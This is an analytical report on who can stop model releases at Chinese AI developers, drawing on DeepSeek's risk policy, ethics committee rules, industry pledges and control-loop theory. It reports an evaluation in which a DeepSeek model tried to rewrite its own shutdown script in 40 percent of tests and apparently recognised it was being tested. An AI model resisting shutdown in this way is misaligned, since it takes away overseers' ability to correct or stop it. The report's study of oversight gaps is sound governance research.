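# Inferring who holds safety decision authority at Chinese frontier AI developers

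## What it takes to stop a model release

DeepSeek, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese developers of large language models, and all three have published models that anyone can download. Before a release, someone inside the company decides that the model is safe enough, and someone may have the power to block it. The companies describe these arrangements only in part, so outsiders have to infer who holds that power from published safety policies, company registry records, stock exchange filings, regulations and press reports.

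Suppose a Chinese frontier AI developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, on Friday. On Wednesday evening, a tester finds that the model can break into a corporate network with very little human help. Who can stop the release?

The tester probably can't stop a model release, because she can only report what she found. A safety committee with a written right to refuse a release may also fail to stop it. If the tester's report is still in a queue when the release is due, the committee has no reason to refuse, and the upload goes ahead. Even if the committee gets the report and votes no in time, the weights still go out if the engineer with the upload credentials answers to the head of the model team, who has promised the founder a release date.

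To stop a model release, someone must have the authority to block it, the test results must reach that person in time, and the people who publish the model must comply. If any of these conditions is missing, the model goes out on schedule. Company documents tend to cover the authority to block a release, which is the easiest of the three to write down.

### The halt as a control loop

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out a method of hazard analysis that treats an organisation or a machine as a hierarchy of control loops. In each loop, a controller issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies the method to AI, the controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. In the Friday case, the controller is the committee, the control action is its order to hold the release, and the controlled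 process is the work of the team with the upload credentials. Feedback includes the test report and the easily forgotten confirmation that the upload did not happen.

The controller also acts on its beliefs about the thing it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. A committee that thinks a new AI model is harmless because the last one was will not order a stop to the release, even if it has firm authority to do so.

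It is hard to tell from outside when a developer received safety feedback. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the assessment on 25 November 2026, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程茜 [Cheng Qian], 2026). If "0813" stands for 13 August, the results became public more than three months after the version date. But DeepSeek may have seen the findings well before then, so the publication date alone does not show whether they arrived in time to affect a release.

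Two of the handbook's warnings apply directly to company policies. The first is that a control structure "does not assume obedience". An arrow on the diagram means only that a channel for the order exists. The second is that people can trigger a response without being in charge. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to react but has no authority over it. Similarly, the tester's report may force the committee to meet, but she cannot stop the release. A sentence such as "the safety team reviews every model" therefore doesn't show whether the team can veto a release or only report on it.

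The number of people who can order a stop also matters. Leveson and Thomas compare a chain of command with an arrangement in which several operators can each abort directly. The second is faster because bad news has to reach only one operator, but each may assume that another has already acted. A chain of command makes responsibility clearer but takes longer, which is a problem when the company has little time left before a release.

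In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modeled a generic AI developer on public materials, mainly the safety frameworks of American labs, and looked for gaps in its control loops. Four control actions, including pausing or restricting a deployment, had no named person or team responsible for them. The materials named a role that could expand deployment but none that could scale it back. The analysis also found that a stop command could come too late because the decision procedure takes too long, or because the warning signal is delayed or lost on its way up.

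Those findings concern coding agents that a lab uses internally, so they apply to Chinese model releases only by analogy. Carlucci and colleagues also note that the companies may have filled the missing roles without disclosing it publicly. Still, if long published frameworks don't specify who can order a stop, shorter ones probably won't either.

### Kinds of authority

Halt authority is the power to stop or delay a release, or to withdraw a model already in service. Launch authority is the power to order a release. One person may hold both, and someone with sole launch authority can always prevent a release by never ordering it, but a committee with a veto usually cannot make the company release anything. Outsiders see far more of launch authority because companies announce launches and name the executives involved. An executive who presents a new model on stage plainly had something to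 do with launching it, but her appearance doesn't show whether she could have held it back against the founder's wishes.

The other distinction is between formal and effective authority. Formal authority is power that a law, charter, contract or written policy assigns, while effective authority is power that others obey in practice. A committee has only formal authority if staff publish models over its objection. A founder whom no policy mentions still has effective authority if nobody would upload a model after he had said no.

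DeepSeek published a summary of its risk management policy on 3 December 2026. Within hours, the reporter 刘晓洁 (Liu Xiaojie, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubted whether companies would strictly carry out safety commitments they had written for themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Only the companies' conduct can answer that, and outsiders have little evidence of it because a release that was stopped rarely makes the news. A committee that has never refused a model may have seen nothing dangerous, or may know that a refusal would have no effect.

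### Hosted and open-weight releases

A company can release a model in two ways. In a hosted release, it offers the model through a website, app or programming interface (API) that it runs and can switch off. In an open-weight release, it publishes the model's parameters for download. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone can then run and modify the model outside the developer's own app or API.

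The safeguards also differ, because much of a hosted model's protection comes from the service, which filters inputs and outputs, limits accounts and monitors use. Publishing the weights does not give users these guardrails, as 刘 (Liu) notes. In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This is only one behaviour in one evaluation, and even the 12 percent rate is concerning. But an approval based on the lower figure covers only the hosted service, since people who download the weights get the model without its guardrails. To account for this, DeepSeek's policy requires a second round of tests, with the service's protections switched off, for any model whose weights it plans to publish,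 according to 赵鹏超 (Zhao Pengchao, 2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*.

Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can lead to harm. For a halt order, these apply very differently to the two kinds of release.

| What goes wrong with the halt order | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The model serves users until somebody acts | The model stays in circulation for good |
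| Somebody gives it when releasing would have been safer | Users stay on an older model, with flaws that the new one repairs | The same, and outside researchers cannot examine the new weights |
| It comes too late | The company switches the model off; harm already done remains | The order has nothing left to act on |
| Somebody lifts it too soon | The company can impose it again | The company cannot impose it again |

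A late decision to stop a hosted model is still useful, though an early one is better. With open weights, a company can delete its own download page but can't remove the copies on other people's machines, so its real choices come before publication. Under DeepSeek's policy, these include pausing the release, substituting another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech) in *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Whoever makes the last decision before the upload therefore matters more than anyone with powers to respond afterwards.

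A company can also offer a model as a hosted service without releasing its weights. In November 2026 Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max as a hosted model but kept the weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Under DeepSeek's policy, approval for hosted service does not count as approval for open weights, according to ChinaTechNews. So different people at the same company may have the power to stop a hosted launch and an open-weight release. Closed weights are weak evidence of a safety decision, since a company may keep them closed because it prefers to charge for access.

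### The three companies and the possible holders

DeepSeek is a private company led and controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025) reports that it registered as a company in Hangzhou in July 2023. Because it is unlisted, it must disclose far less to the public than a listed company does.

Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, spun out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and is now listed in Hong Kong. The listing requires it to publish accounts and disclose its directors and main shareholders.

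Alibaba is a large e-commerce and cloud computing group listed in New York and Hong Kong. Meinhardt and colleagues found that its Qwen models became the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in September 2025. One team within the group builds Qwen, so an order to stop a release could come from the team's head, a division above it or the top of the group.

Meinhardt and colleagues also observe that DeepSeek and Z.ai each concentrate on a single flagship model, while Alibaba has the resources for many at once. A halt at either of the smaller companies would therefore delay its main product, and whoever ordered the halt would probably face more pressure to reverse it.

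Six kinds of people or bodies might have the authority to stop a release at these companies. The founder is the obvious candidate at a young company, because staff are likely to obey him whatever his title is. The board of directors has legal authority over management, but it meets only at intervals. If it first hears of a problem at its next meeting, the model may already have been released.

Chinese rules require an ethics committee (科技伦理委员会) for some kinds of research. 程 (Cheng) reports that DeepSeek's has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. That mix should help test results reach the committee early, but it also means that some of the people judging the model are responsible for shipping it.

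A party organisation is a Chinese Communist Party branch or committee inside the company. Its members may also be managers, which makes it hard to tell which role they are acting in. A state shareholder, such as a government investment fund, has votes and sometimes a board seat, but neither guarantees that it sees safety test results before a model's release. The regulator is outside the company and has power over hosted services in particular, because a public generative AI service in China needs a filing (备案) before launch.

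### Grading the evidence

Claims about who holds authority vary a good deal in how firmly the record supports them, and each one needs a grade.

The grade "stated in a document" applies when a text explicitly assigns a power. Under DeepSeek's policy, for example, the ethics committee must approve models in the two higher risk tiers before the company publishes their weights, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The grade covers only formal authority, and it needs a date because texts change and disappear. The news site 观察者网 (Guancha) found that the policy was gone from DeepSeek's website one day after it was published (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026).

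"Inferred from documents" applies to a conclusion at least one step beyond what the documents state. For example, Exovera reports that a partnership in Ningbo became DeepSeek's registered investor in August 2023. Shareholders of a Chinese limited company ordinarily elect its directors, so whoever cast that partnership's votes could presumably change the company's leadership. That inference fails if a shareholders' agreement provides otherwise or new investors have since come in.

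"Unknown" is for questions that the available records do not settle, such as whether DeepSeek's founder can overrule the ethics committee. Yicai Global and 观察者网 (Guancha) both describe the committee's size and membership, but neither mentions a rule on whether he can overrule it. That omission is not evidence either way. Carlucci and colleagues treat such gaps similarly, marking a requirement as unknown and turning it into a specific request for disclosure.

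A record should list the power to appoint or dismiss a decision-maker separately from the power to decide. In the Ningbo example, a shareholder who can replace the committee's chair next month cannot stop Friday's upload unless the chair listens to him. The chair may well listen, and over several years the power to appoint could shape more releases than any single veto. But this is influence over the person who holds halt authority, and showing that anyone has used it requires separate evidence. A record that merged the two powers would put the largest shareholder at the top of every company without identifying who can tell the engineer on Thursday afternoon to stop the upload.

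## What the companies say about their own release decisions

The most direct evidence about halt authority at any of the three companies is the "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary", a 12-page document that DeepSeek posted on 3 December 2026. It gives the company's ethics committee the power to approve or refuse some releases. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) links to the PDF on DeepSeek's file server. The document summarises an internal policy, so fuller rules may exist that outsiders have not seen.

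DeepSeek starts from a commitment to open weights. According to ChinaTechNews, it then treats each release as a choice of channel and conditions. A committee that starts from that commitment will probably spend more time on how to release a model than on whether to release it.

### Which models need approval

The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation (such as large-scale persuasion or deception) and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. 刘 (Liu) reports that DeepSeek considers a model's tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which it runs, as well as its abilities, so a model that can deceive but has no tendency to do so is assessed differently from one that has that tendency. The tests therefore measure abilities, tendencies and how well the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix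 Tech).

For each risk area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API. It uses the result to place the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment and standard procedures |
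| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards against the risks found, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek has decided not to cross. DeepSeek's categories draw on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published jointly. A single risk area is enough to put a model in L3, so a model with mediocre overall scores could still need the committee's approval if it is unusually good at hacking. DeepSeek must test models in every tier without the service's protections before publishing their weights.

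Because the tiers depend on other companies' models, a rival's release can change which models need the committee's approval. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that slightly outperforms every downloadable model at cyberattacks. It belongs in L2, so the committee must approve the release of its weights. If a rival then releases the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval. The open-weight reference point can only rise, because nobody can recall downloaded weights, so over time increasingly capable models could be released without requiring a committee vote.

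This design is defensible because an attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from the release of a weaker one. But the weaker model may be cheaper to run or easier to misuse, which a comparison of abilities would not show.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, found the model's dangerous abilities to be below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas tested, counting chemical and biological risks separately. If DeepSeek made the same comparison under its new policy, the model would presumably be L1, and releasing its weights would not need the committee's approval, even though the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant tests without guardrails.

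The shutdown resistance figure is harder to interpret because Concordia AI often saw signs that the model knew it was being tested. An L1 model must also pass a safety assessment, and DeepSeek's assessment could well detect the same behaviour. But whoever runs the standard procedures would then decide whether to publish the model.

The assessment also found that the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area, when attackers adapted their attacks to get around its safeguards. A ranking by ability would not capture this weakness. External guardrails, which protect only the hosted service, recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points. Concordia AI concludes that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk".

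### What the committee can refuse

According to Yicai Global, the committee has at least seven members from management and six other teams, including a chair and two vice-chairs. It may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek makes the committee responsible for both carrying out and overseeing the whole policy, so it supervises some of its own work.

The committee has formal authority to halt the release of weights for L2 and L3 models, but its power over hosted releases is much less clear. DeepSeek requires a separate approval for hosted releases, and press accounts of the policy do not identify who gives it. If the committee blocked the release of an L3 model's weights, the company might still be able to offer the model to the public through its API. ChinaTechNews expects that some of DeepSeek's most capable models could end up available only through the API.

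It is also unclear who can use the emergency options. In 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech)'s account, "the company" may pause a release or have the model changed. "The company" could mean the committee, the chief executive or the head of the model team. The committee can withhold its approval, but it may need someone else to order changes to the model.

Several other questions matter for anyone trying to identify who can stop a release:

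| Question | What accounts of the policy establish | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the chair? | The committee has one chair; no appointing person or body is named | Unknown |
| How do members vote? | No voting rule is reported | Unknown |
| Who assigns the tier? | Evaluators work independently of the teams that manage releases; no final decision-maker is named | Unknown |
| Can the founder overrule a refusal? | No rule is reported either way | Unknown |
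| Who approves hosted launches? | Hosted launches need their own approval; no approver is named | Unknown |
| What does DeepSeek publish afterwards? | A statement in the model card on the risks evaluated and the reasons for publication | Stated in a document |

The most important unknown may be who assigns the tier. A committee vote is required only if someone first classifies the model as L2 or L3. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits, so two competent evaluators could disagree about a model near the boundary. An official with the authority to settle that disagreement could avoid a committee vote by choosing L1.

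DeepSeek requires its evaluators to be organisationally independent of the teams that manage releases. This should make it harder for a product manager with a deadline to pick a convenient tier. The separation would help less if both groups reported to the same executive, and the published accounts do not describe either group's reporting line.

An outside evaluator, Concordia AI, provides another check. It designed and ran its own tests, DeepSeek had no control over the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a payment that didn't depend on the results. If DeepSeek classified a model as L1 and a similar assessment found that it outperformed every open-weight model at cyberattacks, the contradiction would be public. But this check would work only if DeepSeek commissioned an assessment for each important model and the results were published before the weights. Concordia AI also helped write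 the framework from which DeepSeek took its red-line categories, so its assessment is not a fully independent test of whether those categories are the right ones.

The voting rule could matter just as much. Suppose the committee has seven members, one from each team, and the security, legal and policy members oppose releasing a model's weights. Under a simple majority, the other four can approve the release. If approval takes two thirds of the votes, they are one vote short, and if it must be unanimous, any member can block it. An outsider therefore can't tell from the membership list alone whether the product side can outvote its critics or a single lawyer can veto a release.

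The accounts of the policy fit three possible roles for the founder, Liang Wenfeng. He might chair the committee himself, since some members come from management. He would then hold part of the formal halt authority, and it would make little sense to ask whether he could overrule the committee. He might instead appoint the chair, which would give him influence over the committee even if he never attended. Or he might be outside the committee and formally bound by its decisions, although as the company's controller he could presumably get the policy rewritten.

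Readers will be able to answer only some of these questions from DeepSeek's model cards. A card that named the tier and the date of the committee's approval would be strong evidence that the process had taken place, but DeepSeek has promised only to describe the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing. For L3 models, the proof of a safety margin goes into internal records, and the company has not committed to releasing the full analysis. A refusal would leave even less public evidence, because DeepSeek may not publish a model card for weights it doesn't release.

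### A committee built to a legal template?

The committee's size and officers resemble those required by China's *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and other bodies issued in 2023. The *Measures* require an institution's ethics committee to have at least seven members, including one chair and several vice-chairs. They apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals, and a company that does AI research in ethically sensitive areas must set up such a committee.

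So the figure of seven is weak evidence about how seriously DeepSeek takes its committee. A company would have chosen at least seven people whether it wanted a strong safety body or wanted only to satisfy the rules. "Science and technology ethics committee" is also the standard legal term, which may be why a body that decides about hacking and bioweapons has "ethics" in its name.

DeepSeek's committee only partly matches the Measures, though. Under the Measures, a committee must include members from outside the institution and people with expertise in ethics and law. DeepSeek draws its members from internal teams and may invite outside experts when it needs them, but an invited expert is not necessarily a member and may have no vote. Either the committee has outside members whom the accounts don't mention, or DeepSeek does not meet the requirement that would do most to make the committee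 independent of management.

The Measures also require at least five members to attend a review meeting and two thirds of those present to agree to a decision. This rule may not apply to releases, because the Measures are written for the review of research activities and do not mention the publication of model weights. DeepSeek could follow the two-thirds rule for research proposals and use a different one for releases. If its committee did use the two-thirds rule for model weights, the three objectors in the example above could block a release at a full meeting of seven, and two could block it at a meeting of five.

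This difference in purpose is the best evidence that the committee is more than a legal formality. A company that only wanted to comply could have set up a committee to review research projects and left releases to its executives. DeepSeek also gave the committee a say over releases of its most capable open-weight models, and announced this publicly, which makes it more embarrassing to ignore a refusal. This suggests that DeepSeek meant the committee to have some real power over releases, though it doesn't show that the committee would keep that power in a conflict with the founder.

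The Measures also require an institution to register a new ethics committee on a national platform within 30 days and to submit its membership, charter and working rules. If DeepSeek registered this committee, the charter should show how members take office and how they vote, so it is probably the most useful single document an outsider could request from the company.

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sought public comment on draft ethics measures specific to AI, which kept committees inside companies as a main channel of review. A Chinese AI developer setting up a governance body therefore had good reason to call it an ethics committee, whatever powers the company planned to give it.

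### How much silence proves

DeepSeek's policy is unusual because most developers publish very little about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report with only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31 models.

Because so few models in the sample have published safety reports, a missing report reveals almost nothing about a particular model. The developer may have tested it thoroughly and kept the results private, or may not have tested it at all, and a missing report is normal in either case. Anyone who treats a missing report as proof that nobody could have stopped the release would have to conclude the same about nearly every model in the sample.

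The figure is an imperfect guide to the three companies. It counts releases, so a developer that publishes dozens of small variants affects the total more than one that publishes a single flagship. It also goes back to 2021, when safety reports were less common and models were much weaker. The rate for flagship models released in late 2026 may be considerably higher. Thorbecke describes a recent change among leading Chinese developers: Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of frontier risks, and Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

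These disclosures still mostly describe models, and a system card can report hundreds of test results without naming anyone who could have acted on them. Moonshot's change to Kimi does show that someone at the company could get a dangerous ability reduced, but not who that person was or whether they could have stopped the release if the reduction had failed.

### Zhipu's staged release

Zhipu's closest equivalent to DeepSeek's procedure is how it released one model, GLM-5.3. Thorbecke reports that the company conducted security reviews before releasing the model's weights in stages.

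A company's statement that it reviewed a model before release and released the weights in stages is better evidence than a general promise to take safety seriously. The review gives the company findings while it can still act on them, and the stages create points at which someone could stop the release. But the release did not necessarily depend on the outcome of the review. The reviewers may have had the right to refuse the release, or they may have written a report for an executive who had already chosen the date.

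Releasing in stages also has a practical limit, because stopping partway does not undo the first stage. Stopping before the second stage still prevents some harm if that stage covers a more capable version, but if it only gives more people access to the same weights, a copy from the first stage may already have spread.

Thorbecke's account does not name anyone at Zhipu who approved the stages or could have cancelled them. It does quote co-founder Tang Jie, who has said that AI systems capable of improving themselves will require international cooperation to keep every country safe. His comment suggests that there is concern about catastrophic risk at the top of the company, which might make it easier for a safety team to get a hearing. Neither the comment nor his position as co-founder establishes that he has halt authority.

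The holder of halt authority over GLM-5.3 is therefore graded "unknown". It is reasonable to infer that someone could delay or divide the release, because Zhipu did divide it. To identify who held that authority, an outsider would need to know who received the security review, what result would have counted as a failure, and whether the release date depended on the review. A signed internal approval form would be more useful for this than another technical report on the model.

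Zhipu's release decisions could also affect DeepSeek's. If a GLM model became the strongest downloadable model in one of the four risk areas, it would set the boundary between L1 and L2 there. By deciding to publish it, an unidentified person at Zhipu would reduce the number of models that DeepSeek's committee has to approve.

### Alibaba's closed flagship

Alibaba introduced new guardrails with its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed, according to Thorbecke. It still published the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December 2026, TechNode reported.

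This may not have been a safety decision, although a company worried about misuse would have good reason to keep its strongest model on its own servers, behind its guardrails, and publish only a weaker one.

A company that cared only about revenue might also give away its smaller model to attract developers and charge for access to its best one. It would have reason to add guardrails too, since business customers and regulators both want a service that does not produce dangerous or embarrassing output. Releasing small models openly while keeping the flagship closed is therefore weak evidence of whether safety or revenue drove the decision.

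Both motives may have played a part. Even then, it would matter whose objection was decisive. If the cloud division kept the weights closed to protect its sales, this shows that the division can block an open-weight release for commercial reasons, but not that a safety team could block one that would be profitable.

Some evidence would distinguish the two explanations. If Alibaba had also held back the hosted service, it would have given up revenue, which would make a purely commercial motive less plausible. Evidence that Qwen4-Max had crossed a published risk threshold would also point towards safety, especially if Alibaba had set the threshold before testing the model. Releasing the weights after engineers had removed a particular dangerous ability would point the same way, because a company protecting its sales would have no reason to release them then.

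Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a paid service and kept its weights closed. The guardrails it announced are compatible with either a commercial or a safety reason for withholding the weights. Someone may have stopped their release on safety grounds, but the closed weights alone don't justify grading that claim even as "inferred from documents". It is also unknown who could have ordered such a stop.

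DeepSeek's new policy would not fully solve this problem if the company kept a future flagship model closed. The policy requires model cards to give the reasons for publishing a model, but accounts of the policy mention no duty to explain why weights stay private. If DeepSeek hosted a model without offering a download, outsiders might still not know whether the ethics committee had refused to release the weights or the company had decided to charge for the model.

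## What a signature on a safety pledge shows

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all signed a Chinese industry pledge on AI safety. Zhipu has also signed an international pledge to hold back any model it can't make safe enough. Neither pledge describes how any one company works. But a company that kept its word would need people in certain jobs, and outsiders can look for them.

### The AIIA Commitments

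China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) launched its AI Safety Commitments with 17 companies on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted the text through the alliance, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026).

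Most of China's leading model developers signed. Besides the three companies, the original signatories were the start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI; the technology groups Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Ant; ByteDance's Volcano Engine; the AI firms SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm; the security company 360; China Mobile; and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had joined by July 2025. This brought the total to 22, the same number CAICT gave in January 2026.

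Commitment I of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) is the clause most relevant to halt authority. In the English text, each company promises to designate a "leader responsible" for AI safety and security and to set up specialised teams for risk assessment and safety governance. Each company also promises to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to take appropriate safety measures when it releases open-source models.

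The Chinese term for this leader, 安全负责人, means "person in charge of safety". It would fit both a vice-president who can block a release and a mid-level manager who writes a report for the people who decide.

None of the other clauses settles which it is. Commitment II requires companies to have experts attack each model in search of weaknesses (red-teaming) before releasing or updating it, but it states no consequence for a bad result. Commitment IV calls for "clear accountability assignments" in an emergency, but only for security incidents in the infrastructure that runs AI systems. The remaining three deal with data protection, transparency and research. No clause gives anyone the power to stop a release. In the Friday case, a company could have a safety leader, a specialised team and a red-team test finished on Wednesday, and still publish the weights on schedule without breaking the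 pledge.

An updated version appeared in July 2025. Concordia AI reports that the first five commitments stayed the same, but the sixth now includes preventing risks in "frontier fields" and a new seventh covers international exchange. The update still leaves the safety leader's powers vague.

### The Seoul Commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its models and which severe risks it would consider intolerable. In the most extreme cases, if its safeguards could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

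Singer (2025) compared the two pledges for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. He found similar and sometimes identical language, but also differences in substance.

| Subject | AIIA Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| People in charge | A leader responsible for safety, with specialised teams | "Accountable governance structures" |
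| Testing | Red-teaming before a release or update | Red-teaming for severe threats |
| Risk limits | Baselines that each company sets | Published thresholds, with input from trusted parties such as home governments |
| Safeguards can't keep risk within the limit | No stated consequence | The company does not develop or deploy the model |
| Open-source releases | Appropriate safety measures | No equivalent line |
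| Data and infrastructure | Detailed security requirements | Less comprehensive |
| Disclosure | Governance measures, and each model's abilities, limitations and risks | A safety framework, due before the Paris summit of February 2025 |

The promise not to deploy bears much more directly on halt authority than anything in the AIIA Commitments. A company can't keep it unless someone there can stop a release, even if that is only the chief executive. But the promise depends on thresholds that the company sets. Until it publishes them, nobody outside the company can show that it should have held a particular model back.

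The promise of accountable governance is weaker, because a company can make someone answerable for a release without giving that person the power to prevent it. Even a detailed framework may not make clear who has that power. Google DeepMind signed in Seoul and has since published and updated a framework, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which independent experts grade nine AI companies, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

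Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by 7 February 2025, when the British government updated its list, according to MLex (2025). A Future of Life Institute table from November 2025 lists DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as not having signed.

Accounts of what the Chinese signatories then published contradict each other. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Zhipu described its safety framework as published, with implementation in progress, and the institute's November table gives the same status. But a month earlier, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their Seoul commitments. In the 2026 survey, Zhipu chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)".

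The later answer is more credible, because a company has little reason to understate its compliance and the Future of Life Institute also concluded that Zhipu had no published framework. In 2025, Zhipu may have counted an internal document or its AIIA pledge as a framework. More than a year after the deadline, people outside the company still could not look up the threshold above which it had promised to withhold models.

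### Who signed, and what happens if they break the promise

A safety pledge is signed by a particular legal entity, and a large corporate group contains many such entities. The entity on the AIIA list is Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd., rather than Alibaba Cloud or the group's listed parent. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name, so the signatory is its Beijing company, although DeepSeek first registered in Hangzhou. If a different company in the group employs the engineers who upload the model weights, the signatory's safety leader may have no formal authority over them.

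The AIIA list names companies but no individuals. The British announcement of the Seoul Commitments does quote Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, on the need for "robust safety measures". According to the Future of Life Institute, he also signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Like Tang Jie's comment on self-improving AI, these statements show concern at the top of the company, but not who can stop a release.

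Both pledges are voluntary. The AIIA signatories describe theirs as a code of conduct "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders", which makes no particular body responsible for checking it. Concordia AI reports that CAICT nonetheless followed up, asking signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams. But CAICT's January 2026 report still describes checking whether companies' disclosures are true as a future task.

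The Seoul Commitments have a similar weakness, because outside groups do much of the checking and often depend on the companies' own answers. Zhipu's framework was listed as published on that basis.

The consequences of a breach are also mild. Concordia AI points out that the AIIA Commitments have no binding enforcement. Singer argues that the ministry's backing still gives them weight, because recommendations from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might keep a voluntary promise because it expects the promise to become law.

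The visible penalty for falling short of the Seoul Commitments has so far been criticism and poor grades. The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu a D- for its safety framework. The institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All four had published frameworks, so outsiders could see what had changed, but they would not know if Zhipu loosened an internal threshold.

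### The 2025 disclosures

In July 2025 AIIA and CAICT opened a website about how companies were carrying out the AIIA Commitments. CAICT counts 43 practices from 18 companies, on subjects including safety team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

This sort of information could identify a holder of halt authority, but Concordia AI found the disclosures fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies. The 18 companies disclosed 43 practices for six commitments, or fewer than three practices each. Unless many of the practices were shared, most companies did not cover all six commitments.

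Neither CAICT's nor Concordia AI's account of the disclosures names a safety team, officer or committee at DeepSeek or Zhipu. CAICT reports that Alibaba has set up an organisation for AI safety governance, but does not say what it is called, who runs it or what it can refuse. CAICT thanks Alibaba (China) for helping with the report, so this description may well come from the company.

CAICT also says that large companies usually assign AI safety to one business department, although managing AI systems involves research, IT, legal and other teams, and that this small department struggles to get the whole group to act. This problem could affect Alibaba in particular. A safety leader in that position could satisfy Commitment I and still be unable to stop another division's launch.

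The Future of Life Institute describes Alibaba's safety work as having two layers, one in the team that builds the Qwen models and one in the group's security team. Either layer might be able to hold up a release, or both might only advise. The institute also mentions that DeepSeek's head of AI governance spoke at a conference in September 2025, which confirms that the position existed but doesn't show that its holder could stop a release.

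Zhipu's survey answers are more informative. In 2025 the company declined to describe its safety research teams, calling the matter confidential, but reported that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this. It also reported having a written emergency plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. In 2026 it gave the same answers and added that it had held a full live drill in the past year.

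Of the roles in these records, the incident commander comes closest to holding halt authority. Zhipu has identified this person internally but not publicly. However, the role begins only in an emergency, and returning to an earlier version works only for a hosted model. An incident commander who can take GLM offline may have no say in whether its weights are released. Zhipu also gave these answers by ticking boxes on a form, and the institute did not publish the plan itself.

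Another of Zhipu's 2025 answers suggests a rule that applies before release. The company reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if safety tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, defined in the survey as a level that bars deployment. If the answer is accurate, Zhipu had such a threshold and someone had to decide whether a model exceeded it, but the survey had no question about who made that decision.

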